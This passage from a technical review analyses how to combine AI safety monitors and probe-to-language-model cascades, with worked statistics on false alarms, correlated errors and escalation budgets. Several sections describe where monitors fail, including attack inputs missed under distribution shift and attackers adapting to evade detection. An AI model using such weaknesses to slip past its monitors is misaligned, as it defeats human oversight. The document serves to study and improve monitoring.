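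Held-out results are necessary because a rule looks better on the data used to choose it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examines an oracle that picks how many answers to sample from a model for each problem. The oracle appeared to gain 14 points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. When a slightly restricted version of the oracle chose the number on half of the samples and was scored on the other half, its score fell by 2.2 and 2.6 points. After allowing for the remaining bias, the paper estimates that the available gains are more likely 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

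Shihab and colleagues add that a report on a trained router should describe the model pool, the information available to the router, the amount of training data and the search for good settings.

The table applies the five requirements to the three main claims.

| | Fowler and colleagues, 82% fewer errors | Epoch AI, 57% of FrontierMath | Sakana AI, over 30% of ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% (best on each benchmark) or 69% (one model for all) | 29% in one run | 27.5% with the same search, any correct |
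| Runs per task | 210 (21 models, ten runs each) | 127, spread unevenly over models | Up to 250 calls |
| Selection rule | Perfect judge | Answer key | Answer key, with a simple rule reported separately |
| Cost | $9.34 per question, compared with $0.17, excluding judging | Not reported | Number of calls only |
| Held-out result for a usable selector | None | None | 19.2% with the simple rule, but no separate data for choosing the rule described |

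## What does the best of several safety monitors mean, and can it be reached?

When several models answer a question, a system must choose one answer to return, and the others go unused. Safety monitors only give scores or yes-or-no verdicts, so a system can act on all of them. If it alerts whenever any monitor does, it catches every harmful case that at least one monitor catches, which matches the oracle's detection of harm without a selector. But this any-alert rule also raises every monitor's false alarms. The oracle avoids most of them by using information about which alarms are false, and a system with that information would not need monitors.

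### One million interactions

Suppose two monitors check one million interactions, of which 100 are harmful. Each monitor catches 80% of the harmful interactions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Within each group, one monitor's errors are independent of the other's.

At least one monitor catches a harmful case with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. At least one flags a harmless case with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%, and both flag it with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. The oracle uses the correct verdict whenever either monitor gives it, so it raises a false alarm only when both monitors flag a harmless case.

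| Rule | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80 | 20,000 | 1 in 251 |
| Alert if any monitor does | 96 | 39,600 | 1 in 413 |
| Alert only if both do | 64 | 400 | 1 in 7 |
| Oracle | 96 | 400 | 1 in 5 |

The oracle catches the same harmful interactions as the any-alert rule but raises only the false alarms that the both-alert rule raises. The oracle and the two rules differ only on the 39,228 interactions that exactly one monitor flags, 32 of which are harmful. The any-alert rule flags all of them, the both-alert rule flags none, and the oracle flags only the 32 harmful ones.

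In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive the same formulas for medical tests. They note that when a disease is rare, most errors are false positives, which favors requiring both tests to be positive. For monitors, if a reviewer needed five minutes per alert, the any-alert rule would take about 3,300 hours of work and the both-alert rule about 39. However, the both-alert rule misses 36 harmful cases, compared with 4 for the any-alert rule.

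Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here. In the example, the oracle makes 404 errors (4 misses and 400 false alarms), while a system that never alerts makes 100. A recovered fraction based on accuracy, as used for question answering, would therefore score monitors higher for not alerting.

### Matching the number of false alarms

The any-alert rule caught 16 more cases than one monitor but raised twice as many false alarms. A single monitor that produces a score can also catch more if its developer lowers the threshold for an alert. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) accounts for this when comparing monitors with a model's own refusals by setting each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flags exactly as many harmless items as the model refused.

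To do the same in the example, suppose each monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless interactions and one, centered higher, for harmful interactions. The 80% and 2% rates imply that the centers are 2.9 standard deviations apart. If the developer lowers one monitor's threshold until it produces 39,600 false alarms, it catches 87 harmful cases. At that number of false alarms, the second monitor therefore adds 9 cases under the any-alert rule, not 16.

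### Combining scores instead of alerts

A yes-or-no alert discards information about how high each monitor's score was. An interaction that scores just below both monitors' thresholds triggers no alert, even though two high scores can be stronger evidence of harm than one slightly higher score and one ordinary one.

The best way to combine scores follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics. For each interaction, the system calculates

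likelihood ratio = P(these scores if harmful) / P(these scores if harmless)

and alerts when the ratio is above a threshold, which the developer sets to use up the permitted false alarms. No other rule based on the same scores catches more harm within that limit, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, proves. Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, use the lemma to find the best rule for combining several classifiers. They prove that it gives the best possible trade-off between detections and false alarms.

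With yes-or-no verdicts from the original thresholds, the ratio has three possible values:

- Both monitors alert: 0.64 / 0.0004 = 1,600
- Exactly one alerts: 0.32 / 0.0392 = 8.2
- Neither alerts: 0.04 / 0.9604 = 0.04

The system should therefore flag double alerts first and add single alerts only if the limit on false alarms allows it. With a limit of 20,000 false alarms, it can flag all the double alerts and half of the single ones, which catches 64 + 16 = 80 harmful cases. One monitor alone also catches 80, so no combination of these yes-or-no verdicts catches more at this limit.

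Using the scores themselves works much better. When the monitors' scores are independent, the system can multiply their likelihood ratios. For two equally good monitors with the bell-shaped scores above, this amounts to adding the scores. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful cases each rule catches when the developer sets the thresholds to give the stated number of false alarms.

| Rule | With 400 false alarms | With 20,000 false alarms |
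|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 32 | 80 |
| Any-alert | 45 | 92 |
| Both-alert | 64 | 93 |
| Sum of scores | 77 | 98 |
| Oracle | 96 | almost 100 |

With 400 false alarms, the best possible rule using only these two scores catches 77 cases. This corresponds to the signal-restricted gain of a router. The oracle catches 19 more, which is possible only with hindsight.

A developer has to estimate the likelihood ratios from labeled examples, which is difficult when harmful examples are scarce. The best rule may also treat the monitors unequally. Böttcher and colleagues give the example of three Covid tests that each detect between 68% and 75% of infections. One efficient rule counts a person as infected if the test with the fewest false positives is positive or if both of the others are. They calculate that this rule would detect 84.6% of infections with a false-positive rate of 0.003%. Counting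 a person as infected if any of the three tests is positive would detect 97.5%, with a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Both calculations assume that the tests' errors are independent, which Böttcher and colleagues warn may not hold for these tests.

### When monitors miss the same cases

Two monitors may both miss harm that someone has disguised well. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give formulas for combining tests whose errors are correlated. If m is each monitor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of harmful cases that both miss is

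m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, both monitors miss 12 of the 100 harmful cases instead of 4. The same formula gives the number of false alarms they share. Each table entry lists the harmful cases caught, then the false alarms.

| Rule | Independent errors | Misses correlated at 0.5 | Misses and false alarms correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alert | 96; 39,600 | 88; 39,600 | 88; 29,800 |
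| Both-alert | 64; 400 | 72; 400 | 72; 10,200 |
| Oracle | 96; 400 | 88; 400 | 88; 10,200 |

When both monitors miss the same cases, the oracle and the any-alert rule both detect fewer of them, because no selector can choose a correct verdict that neither monitor gave. When the monitors share false alarms, the any-alert rule raises fewer false alarms in total, but the both-alert rule raises about 25 times as many as before.

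Adding the two monitors' scores also works less well when the scores are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 among both harmful and harmless cases, the sum catches 50 harmful cases instead of 77 with 400 false alarms, and 90 instead of 98 with 20,000.

The monitors' individual error rates don't show how much their errors overlap. Böttcher and colleagues give limits that hold for any amount of overlap. Within these limits, the any-alert rule in the example could catch 80 to 100 harmful cases and raise 20,000 to 40,000 false alarms. A developer can narrow these ranges only by running both monitors on the same cases.

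A medical example from Fanshawe and colleagues shows how misleading it can be to assume independent errors. A stool test for colorectal cancer caught 9 of 10 cancers. Repeating it missed the same patient and gave 48 new false positives among 1,299 people without cancer. With independent errors, the repeat should have raised the detection rate from 90% to 99%. Ten cancers are too few to measure the detection rate well, but the two results were also correlated (0.48) among the people without cancer.

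### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often fail on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set of questions, with answers from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

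This measure says little about a yes-or-no monitor, because two monitors that are both wrong have necessarily given the same wrong verdict. What matters is how often they are wrong on the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of this kind:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

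Agreement here means that two models are both right or both wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agreed 91% of the time instead, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' probabilities and for whether their wrong answers differ. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

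In the same study, language models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A monitor may therefore be more likely to miss errors made by a model that resembles it.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

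If the misses of the two monitors in the example had this correlation, the any-alert rule would catch 87 harmful cases instead of 96. If their false alarms were independent, the rule would still produce 39,600 false alarms. One monitor with a lower threshold also catches 87 cases with that many false alarms, so the second monitor would add nothing. If the false alarms were as correlated as the misses, the rule would produce about 28,600 false alarms and catch only about 3 more cases than one monitor with the same number. This is only an illustration, because judging which response is better differs from detecting rare harm.

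Researchers often summarize shared errors as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 votes. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two similar tests it scored lower than the best judge. Other established ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

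However, the effective number doesn't reliably predict whether a panel will help. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges were worth only 2.6 votes but still beat every individual judge when combined. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, adding weaker judges raised the effective number but didn't always improve the result. A mixed panel of 11 was worth 3.8 judges, compared with 1.4 for the three strong ones, yet its majority vote was less accurate (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

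Shared errors also hurt a majority vote more than the any-alert rule, which needs only one monitor to be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered 98.4% of questions correctly. The best single model scored 90.5% and the majority vote 84.3%, so voting had a recovered fraction of −0.78. With 15 monitors, the any-alert rule could catch harm that only a few of them detect, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever any one of them did.

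Studies disagree about how much of the overlap in errors comes from some cases being hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed and found that it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in the main test. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tests how well language models interpret their teammates, attributes most shared errors to difficulty. Its statistical model uses only difficulty and the language models' accuracy, and predicts joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The two results may be compatible, since a question can be easy for people and still hard for every language model. Using a mix of different models as monitors doesn't remove this shared difficulty.

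There is less evidence on monitors themselves. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, compared 24 language-model monitors and found that better monitors agreed more with each other, and that panels of better monitors improved less on their best member.

Monitors that work in different ways might miss fewer of the same cases. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining an activation probe with a language-model monitor improved detection even when the language model was the weaker of the two, which suggests that they make different errors. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and their best language-model monitor caught 55%. If the misses were independent, at least one of the two would catch 74% of cases, but the figure could be anywhere from 55% to 98%, depending on how much the misses overlap. A different design doesn't guarantee different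 errors, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a separate kind of model built for making decisions.

### A recovered fraction for monitors

The any-alert rule catches as much harm as an oracle with the same thresholds, so a recovered fraction that ignored false alarms would always give it a perfect score of 1. A useful definition compares systems at the same false-alarm rate and cost. The formula is the same as for routers, but each score is the share of harmful cases caught at a stated false-alarm rate. The best single monitor is the best one available for the cost of the whole system, so a pair of cheap monitors may be compared with one larger monitor. The oracle uses the system's pool of monitors without a cost limit. Its thresholds are low enough that the share of harmless cases flagged by every monitor equals the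 permitted false-alarm rate.

The table applies this definition to the example with independent errors, assuming that a larger budget wouldn't buy a better single monitor.

| Rule | With 400 false alarms | With 20,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any-alert | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Both-alert | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Sum of scores | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The same rule can recover three times as much of the gap at one false-alarm rate as at another, so the fraction recovered means little unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it. The fraction can also exceed 1 if harm can be detected only by combining the monitors' scores, because this oracle can only choose among their separate verdicts.

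Developers should set thresholds on different data from the test cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does this, giving most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated traffic. Developers should then report the false-alarm rate on the test cases, because it may differ from the target. Measuring a very low rate takes many harmless examples. At a rate of 0.04%, 10,000 such examples would produce about four false alarms, but four false alarms would also be consistent with true rates from about 0.01% to 0.1%.

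The cost should include only the monitors that the system runs on each case. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* does this for medical tests by counting the cost of a further test only when earlier results make it necessary. Suppose the first monitor in the example costs 1 unit per interaction and the second costs 100. Under the both-alert rule, the second monitor needs to run only on cases the first one flags, while under the any-alert rule it needs to run only on cases the first one doesn't flag. With 20,000 false alarms, the two rules catch almost the same number of harmful cases, 93 and 92, but the both-alert rule costs about 15 units per interaction and the any-alert rule about 100.

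## How much do cascades of safety monitors recover?

None of the main studies of monitor cascades reports enough results to calculate what fraction of an oracle's advantage the cascade recovered. But they show that a cascade can match a good language-model monitor at between half and a fiftieth of its cost. The best cascades were about as accurate as the best single monitor, or slightly more accurate. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an oracle score for a pair of monitors that is much higher than either monitor's own score. Its selector roughly matched the larger monitor, which suggests that it recovered little of the oracle's advantage.

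### Good and bad calls to the expert

In these cascades, a probe scores every input and an escalation rule sends some inputs to a language model, the expert. The system then either replaces the probe's score with the expert's or averages the two, and this choice affects how much a good or bad call to the expert matters. The table shows two made-up inputs with the same probe score, and the system raises an alert if the final score is above 0.5. A positive delegation value means that the expert's score is closer to the correct label than the probe's.

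| Input | Probe | Expert | Delegation value | Result if the expert's score replaces the probe's | Result if the system averages them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.70 | 0.80, caught | 0.45, missed |
| Harmless | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.60 | 0.70, false alarm | 0.40, no alert |

Replacing the score gives the full benefit of the good call and the full damage of the bad one, while averaging reduces both. An oracle would escalate only the harmful input.

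Pona and colleagues define effective delegation capacity as the share of inputs with a positive delegation value. A system that has to escalate more than this share will escalate some inputs where escalation moves the score away from the correct label.

### Escalating the probe's most uncertain cases

McKenzie and colleagues escalate the cases their probe is least certain about. The probe reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, which they assume is already answering the user, and predicts whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning it could lead to significant harm. They rank all the cases by probe score, send the k% nearest the median to the expert, and average the expert's score with the probe's. If k is 20, the expert scores the cases between the 40th and 60th percentiles. They use the median instead of a score of 0.5 because the probe tends to underestimate the stakes, so it isn't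 necessarily least reliable at 0.5.

The performance measure is AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen high-stakes case above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. The probe alone averaged 0.916 over six test sets.

The cascade typically matched an expert's performance with a third to half of the compute. For example, a cascade that sent a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters only the 40% of cases with probe scores nearest the median did as well as that model checking every case alone. The probe uses almost no compute, so calling the expert on 40% of cases cuts compute by a factor of about 2.5. McKenzie and colleagues also tried escalating the cases with the highest or lowest scores, and either replacing the probe's score with the expert's or taking the higher of the two. Escalating cases near the median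 and averaging the two scores gave the most consistent results.

Some two-monitor cascades did better than either monitor alone. A cascade with the strongest expert, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, came close to that expert's performance but didn't exceed it. Without a compute limit, using the expert alone would be at least as good. The study doesn't test an oracle rule for choosing between monitors, so it doesn't show how much a better selector could have gained. It also gives two different averages for the prompted Llama-3.3-70B on the six test sets, 0.929 and 0.970, which means the model's lead over the probe could be 1.3 or 5.4 points.

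One pair did much worse than the probe alone. Its expert was a prompted Gemma-3-1B, which averaged only 0.713. Averaging the scores limits the harm from a single bad call, but a poor expert can still make the pair worse than the probe.

### Predicting when the expert will help

As with cascades of language models, the first stage's uncertainty doesn't show whether the second stage would do better. In their method, Calibrate-Then-Delegate (CTD), Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict delegation value from the same activations.

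The training data came from running both the safety probe and the expert on labeled examples and calculating each example's true delegation value. The second probe learned to predict these values by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. When the system is running, this prediction needs neither the true label nor a call to the expert, and it takes almost no compute.

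The tests used four of the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues: conversations involving harmful requests (Anthropic HH), clinical notes (MTSamples), doctor-patient conversations (MTS-Dialog), and requests involving software tools (ToolACE). They provided 1,380 examples for training the second probe and 1,586 for calibration and testing. The safety probe used the activations of Llama-3.2-1B. The strong expert, Gemma-3-27B, was much better than the probe. The weak expert was Llama-3.2-1B itself, prompted to judge the text, and it was worse overall than the probe trained on its activations.

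Two cases show how the methods differ when the strong expert may see 20% of a batch of 128 cases:

- The probe correctly rated a routine report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, but it was the 24th most uncertain case in the batch. The uncertainty rule escalated it, and the expert wrongly rated it as high-stakes. The delegation value was −0.95. The second probe predicted −0.66, so CTD didn't escalate the case.
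- In a conversation about damaging someone's car, the probe gave a high-stakes probability of only 0.00025. Because the probe was so confident, the case ranked 100th for uncertainty and never reached the expert, which would have rated it correctly. The second probe predicted a large benefit, and CTD escalated the case.

The paper's first version gives the average delegation value of the escalated cases in each dataset. The table combines these values into a rough average per call at a 20% budget, assuming the three larger datasets supplied equal numbers of test cases.

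| How the system chooses cases | Strong expert | Weak expert |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Most uncertain | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| CTD | +0.39 | +0.21 |

With the strong expert, choosing the most uncertain cases was only slightly better than choosing at random, while CTD gained about twice as much per call. With the weak expert, the average call did harm under the uncertainty rule but helped under CTD.

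Part of CTD's advantage may come from recognizing which dataset a case belongs to, much as routers learn to recognize broad kinds of question. With the strong expert, CTD escalated 37.7% of the Anthropic HH cases, where the expert helped most on average, while the uncertainty rule escalated 11.9%. But CTD also chose well among cases from the same dataset. On MTSamples, its calls to the expert had an average value of +0.42, compared with −0.08 for the uncertainty rule's calls.

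A later version of the paper uses probes that learn which parts of a text to weight most heavily. At a 35% budget, CTD gained 4.0 AUROC points over escalation based on uncertainty. The two methods also merged scores differently, so some of this gain may not come from how CTD chose cases. Pona and colleagues ran comparisons with the same merging rule for every method, but they show the results only as graphs.

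The second probe's predictions are still far from perfect. Their rank correlation with true delegation value was 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one, where 1 would mean the probe put every case in the right order. The simpler probes in the first version reached 0.27 and 0.49.

Pona and colleagues also test an oracle that ranks cases by their true delegation value. They plot its results, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives the numbers, so we cannot state the recovered fraction. Anyone who calculates it from the underlying data should use the oracle's best result at or below each budget, because the plotted oracle has to use its whole budget and so must also make harmful calls when the budget is large.

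### Setting the escalation threshold

The uncertainty rule needs a whole batch of cases before it can decide which to escalate, and it always escalates the same number. CTD instead escalates any case whose predicted delegation value is above a fixed threshold, so it can decide as each case arrives. To choose a threshold that respects the budget, Pona and colleagues use separate calibration data:

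1. They start with 100 possible thresholds and estimate each one's escalation rate and performance on 30% of the calibration data.
2. They discard any threshold if another one performs at least as well and escalates no more cases, with a strict improvement on one of the two measures.
3. On the other 70%, they test the remaining thresholds, starting with the one that escalates the fewest cases. A threshold passes if its escalation count would be unlikely, with a probability below 10%, for a rule whose true rate exceeded the budget.
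4. They stop at the first failure and choose the best-performing threshold among those that passed.

Suppose the budget is 20%. The last 70% of the calibration data is about 555 cases, so a rule with a true escalation rate of exactly 20% would escalate 111 of them on average. A threshold passes the test only if it escalates no more than about 98, or 17.7%. This 2.3-point margin makes it fairly certain that the true rate is within the budget.

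Across 500 random splits of the data with a 30% budget, the chosen threshold exceeded the budget on new cases in 3.0% of splits with the strong expert and 4.0% with the weak one, well below the permitted 10%.

Removing inefficient thresholds in the second step also prevents the system from calling the expert just because the budget allows it. With the weak expert, CTD stopped escalating cases when further calls would have lowered performance, while methods that had to use their whole budget got much worse. Much of the harm from forced calls came from replacing the probe's score with the expert's. When the system averaged the two scores instead, performance stayed close to the probe's own.

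In the first version, the largest gains across budgets of up to 95% are 11 AUROC points and 19 points of accuracy over the uncertainty rule with the weak expert. These gains are partly due to how badly the uncertainty rule did when it had to send most cases to an expert worse than the probe. An uncertainty rule with a calibrated threshold also avoided this decline.

The budget guarantee limits how many cases the system escalates but doesn't ensure that it detects harm. The later version can also test whether a threshold meets a minimum accuracy, with targets of 80% for the strong expert and 78% for the weak one. Systems chosen with this test missed the target in 4.2% to 6.4% of random splits, depending on the probe design. Systems whose threshold was chosen only because it met the target on the calibration data missed it in 41.2% to 47.2%. The stricter test sometimes accepts no threshold.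 With the simplest probe and the weak expert, it accepted a threshold in only 18.4% of splits.

### Two guard models and their oracle

Lee and colleagues built a selector that chooses between two guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or harmful. Llama-Guard-3-1B has about 1 billion parameters, and Llama-Guard-3-8B has about 8 billion. The oracle uses the larger model's verdict only when it is right and the smaller model's is wrong. The table gives results on WildGuardMix, a safety test set with 1,689 examples. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are harmful with the share of harmful cases that are flagged, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

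| Monitor | F1 | Share of cases judged by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller guard model | 0.670 | 0% |
| Larger guard model | 0.705 | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.810 | 5.09% |

The oracle needed the larger model's verdict on only about 86 cases. Its F1 was still 0.105 higher than the larger model's, because the larger model made mistakes on cases that the smaller model got right.

SafeRoute, the real selector, is a small neural network that takes the smaller model's internal representation of each case as input. Lee and colleagues labeled training cases 1 if only the larger model was right and 0 otherwise, and trained the network to predict these labels. They report that SafeRoute's F1 was comparable to the larger model's, but they show the scores only on graphs, so the exact fraction recovered isn't available.

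If SafeRoute exactly matched the larger model on WildGuardMix, its recovered fraction would be 0 measured from the larger model and 25% measured from the smaller one (0.035 of the 0.140 F1 gap to the oracle). Someone who can run the larger model on every case would then only save computation, while someone who currently uses the smaller one would also get better detection. Neither fraction would be measured at an equal false-alarm rate, because F1 lets that rate vary.

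SafeRoute was considerably better than a rule based on the smaller model's uncertainty at finding the right cases to escalate, those where only the larger model was right. Lee and colleagues measured this with F1, and SafeRoute averaged 0.50 over six test sets, compared with 0.35 for the uncertainty rule. The uncertainty rule did better on one of the six, a moderation dataset from OpenAI, where it scored 0.42 and SafeRoute scored 0.35.

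SafeRoute doesn't use any information about what the larger model computes for a new case. When Lee and colleagues added the larger model's internal representations, accuracy improved, but the system became slower than running the larger model alone. A better signal for when to escalate is useful only if it takes much less compute than the larger model's answer.

SafeRoute also gives the training label 0 to both unnecessary and harmful calls to the larger model. A call is unnecessary when both models are right, which only wastes computation, and harmful when only the smaller one is right, which creates an error. Delegation value is near zero for unnecessary calls and negative for harmful ones. In Pona and colleagues' own system, with the weak expert and a 50% budget, predicting delegation value instead of a yes-or-no label improved AUROC by 2.6 points and accuracy by 3.8 points. At a 10%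 budget, the yes-or-no label did slightly better. Predicting delegation value seems to help most when the budget is large enough for harmful calls to become common.

### Nested probes

A cascade doesn't have to end in a separate language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build one from a single probe that can stop at any of five levels. The first level is an ordinary linear probe, which adds up the monitored model's activations with a learned weight for each. Every further level adds a term that captures more complicated combinations of activations:

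score = b + w·z + Σᵣ λᵣ(z·uᵣ)² + further terms up to the fifth power

Here z is the list of activations, and the other letters are learned numbers or lists of numbers. Oldfield and colleagues train the levels one at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed, so the probe gives a usable answer at whichever level it stops.

After each level, the system converts the score into a probability of harm and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, it would stop after the first level if the probability were 0.97 but go on to the second if it were 0.60. This cascade often matched the full five-level probe while using only slightly more parameters per input than the linear probe.

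It therefore recovered most of the advantage of the stage that uses the most compute, but that advantage was small. The table shows F1 (%) on the WildGuardMix test set for probes on four language models.

| Monitored model | Linear probe | Full five-level probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

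The study has no oracle, so these differences measure what the extra levels add, not what perfect selection among the levels could add. All five levels read the same activations, so they may miss more of the same cases than a probe and a separate language model would. Oldfield and colleagues suggest that a language model could be the final stage after the nested probe.

### Google's probes for Gemini

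Google uses activation probes in the public versions of its Gemini models to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind them, which covers requests for help with cyberattacks, and also tests a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats an input as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a language model. The paper says that Google has deployed the probes, but not that it has deployed the cascade.

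The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, with the probe that the researchers selected for further tests. The average for missed attacks covers the paper's five attack datasets.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Very long ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
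| Harmless conversations about security flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Attacks missed, average of five datasets | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% |

The weighted error looks low because it gives by far the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The published totals fit this formula, where each term is an average over the datasets of that kind:

weighted error = (50 × false alarms on ordinary requests + 2 × false alarms on harmless security requests + 5 × missed attacks) / 57

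For Flash, the weighted error is (50 × 0.5 + 2 × 16.9 + 5 × 11.5) / 57, or about 2.04%. Google's researchers chose the weights because real attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users does substantial harm, which is reasonable for a widely used product. But a monitor with an error of about 2% on this scale can still miss more than a tenth of attacks.

Pairing the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy. The researchers plotted the cascade's results for many thresholds on the test data, which may make its best result look slightly too good. They don't report the cascade's errors for each dataset, so its gain could come from fewer false alarms, fewer missed attacks or both.

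Beyond a certain point, escalating to the language model more often raised the error. Cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the expert did better than those with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost. A cascade can lose accuracy by relying too much on its second stage, as also happened with the weak expert in the tests by Pona and colleagues.

The Gemini study doesn't measure an oracle or report how many attacks the deployed probes catch in real traffic. It also covers only inputs, so it doesn't show how well a monitor would judge the model's responses.

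Anthropic has also developed cascades that begin with an activation probe. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Anthropic researchers showed in 2025 that such a cascade could achieve most of a language-model monitor's performance for little more than the cost of the probe. The paper also cites Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), whose probes use activations from every layer of the monitored model. Google's probes use a single layer, and the Google researchers did not test the all-layer design, so their results don't show which is better.

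### When the inputs change

A cascade's probe, escalation rule and thresholds all depend on past data, so they may stop working well when the inputs change, even if the expert is still reliable. The budget guarantee in CTD assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If a new group of users sends more cases with a high predicted delegation value, the system will escalate more than its budget allows.

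Detection can also get worse without any change in the number of escalated cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that a standard linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of a kind of attack input absent from its training data. The probe the researchers selected, which also had no training examples of that kind, missed 8.6% and 3.0%, respectively. The standard probe would have been a poor first stage for the unfamiliar inputs, because a two-threshold cascade never sends the expert a case that the probe confidently classifies as harmless.

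Results can differ widely even between parts of one public dataset. For the full nested probe on Gemma-3-27B, Oldfield and colleagues report an F1 of 98.3 on held-out examples from the training set of WildGuardMix and 88.9 on its separate test set. That 9.4-point drop is much larger than the 0.8 points that the extra levels added on the test set. A developer who compared designs only on examples from the training set could seriously misjudge how well any of them would work.

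Training a probe further on a few labeled examples from the new setting can improve it. McKenzie and colleagues saw gains with as few as 32 examples from the same source as the test cases, and with more, their probe did better than their best prompted language model. This training takes little compute, but someone first has to notice that the inputs have changed and label the new examples.

The studies also leave out many of the hardest cases. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their test data and removed cases that it gave a middling score or labelled with low confidence. Pona and colleagues used four of the same datasets. In real use, a cascade also has to judge ambiguous cases, and the probe and the expert may disagree most on those.

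Attackers can also adapt their inputs to evade the monitor. The Gemini researchers say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who do this. The fraction recovered on a fixed set of attacks is therefore likely to be higher than the fraction recovered against attackers who adapt.

### When harm is rare

The test sets used by McKenzie and colleagues and Pona and colleagues contain equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, so the median score is likely to fall near the boundary between the two groups, where uncertain cases are found. But if only 100 of a million interactions are harmful, the median case is an ordinary harmless one. Escalating the 20% of cases nearest the median would then send 200,000 mostly routine interactions to the expert and leave out most of the suspicious ones. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this rule for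 a deployed system.

When harm is rare, false alarms also limit the savings. McKenzie and colleagues consider false-alarm rates of 20% to 40% acceptable for a first stage whose alerts lead only to further checks. In a million interactions, a probe with those rates would send about 200,000 to 400,000 harmless cases to the expert. The cascade would then cost between a fifth and two fifths as much as running the expert on everything, compared with a fiftieth in the Gemini study.

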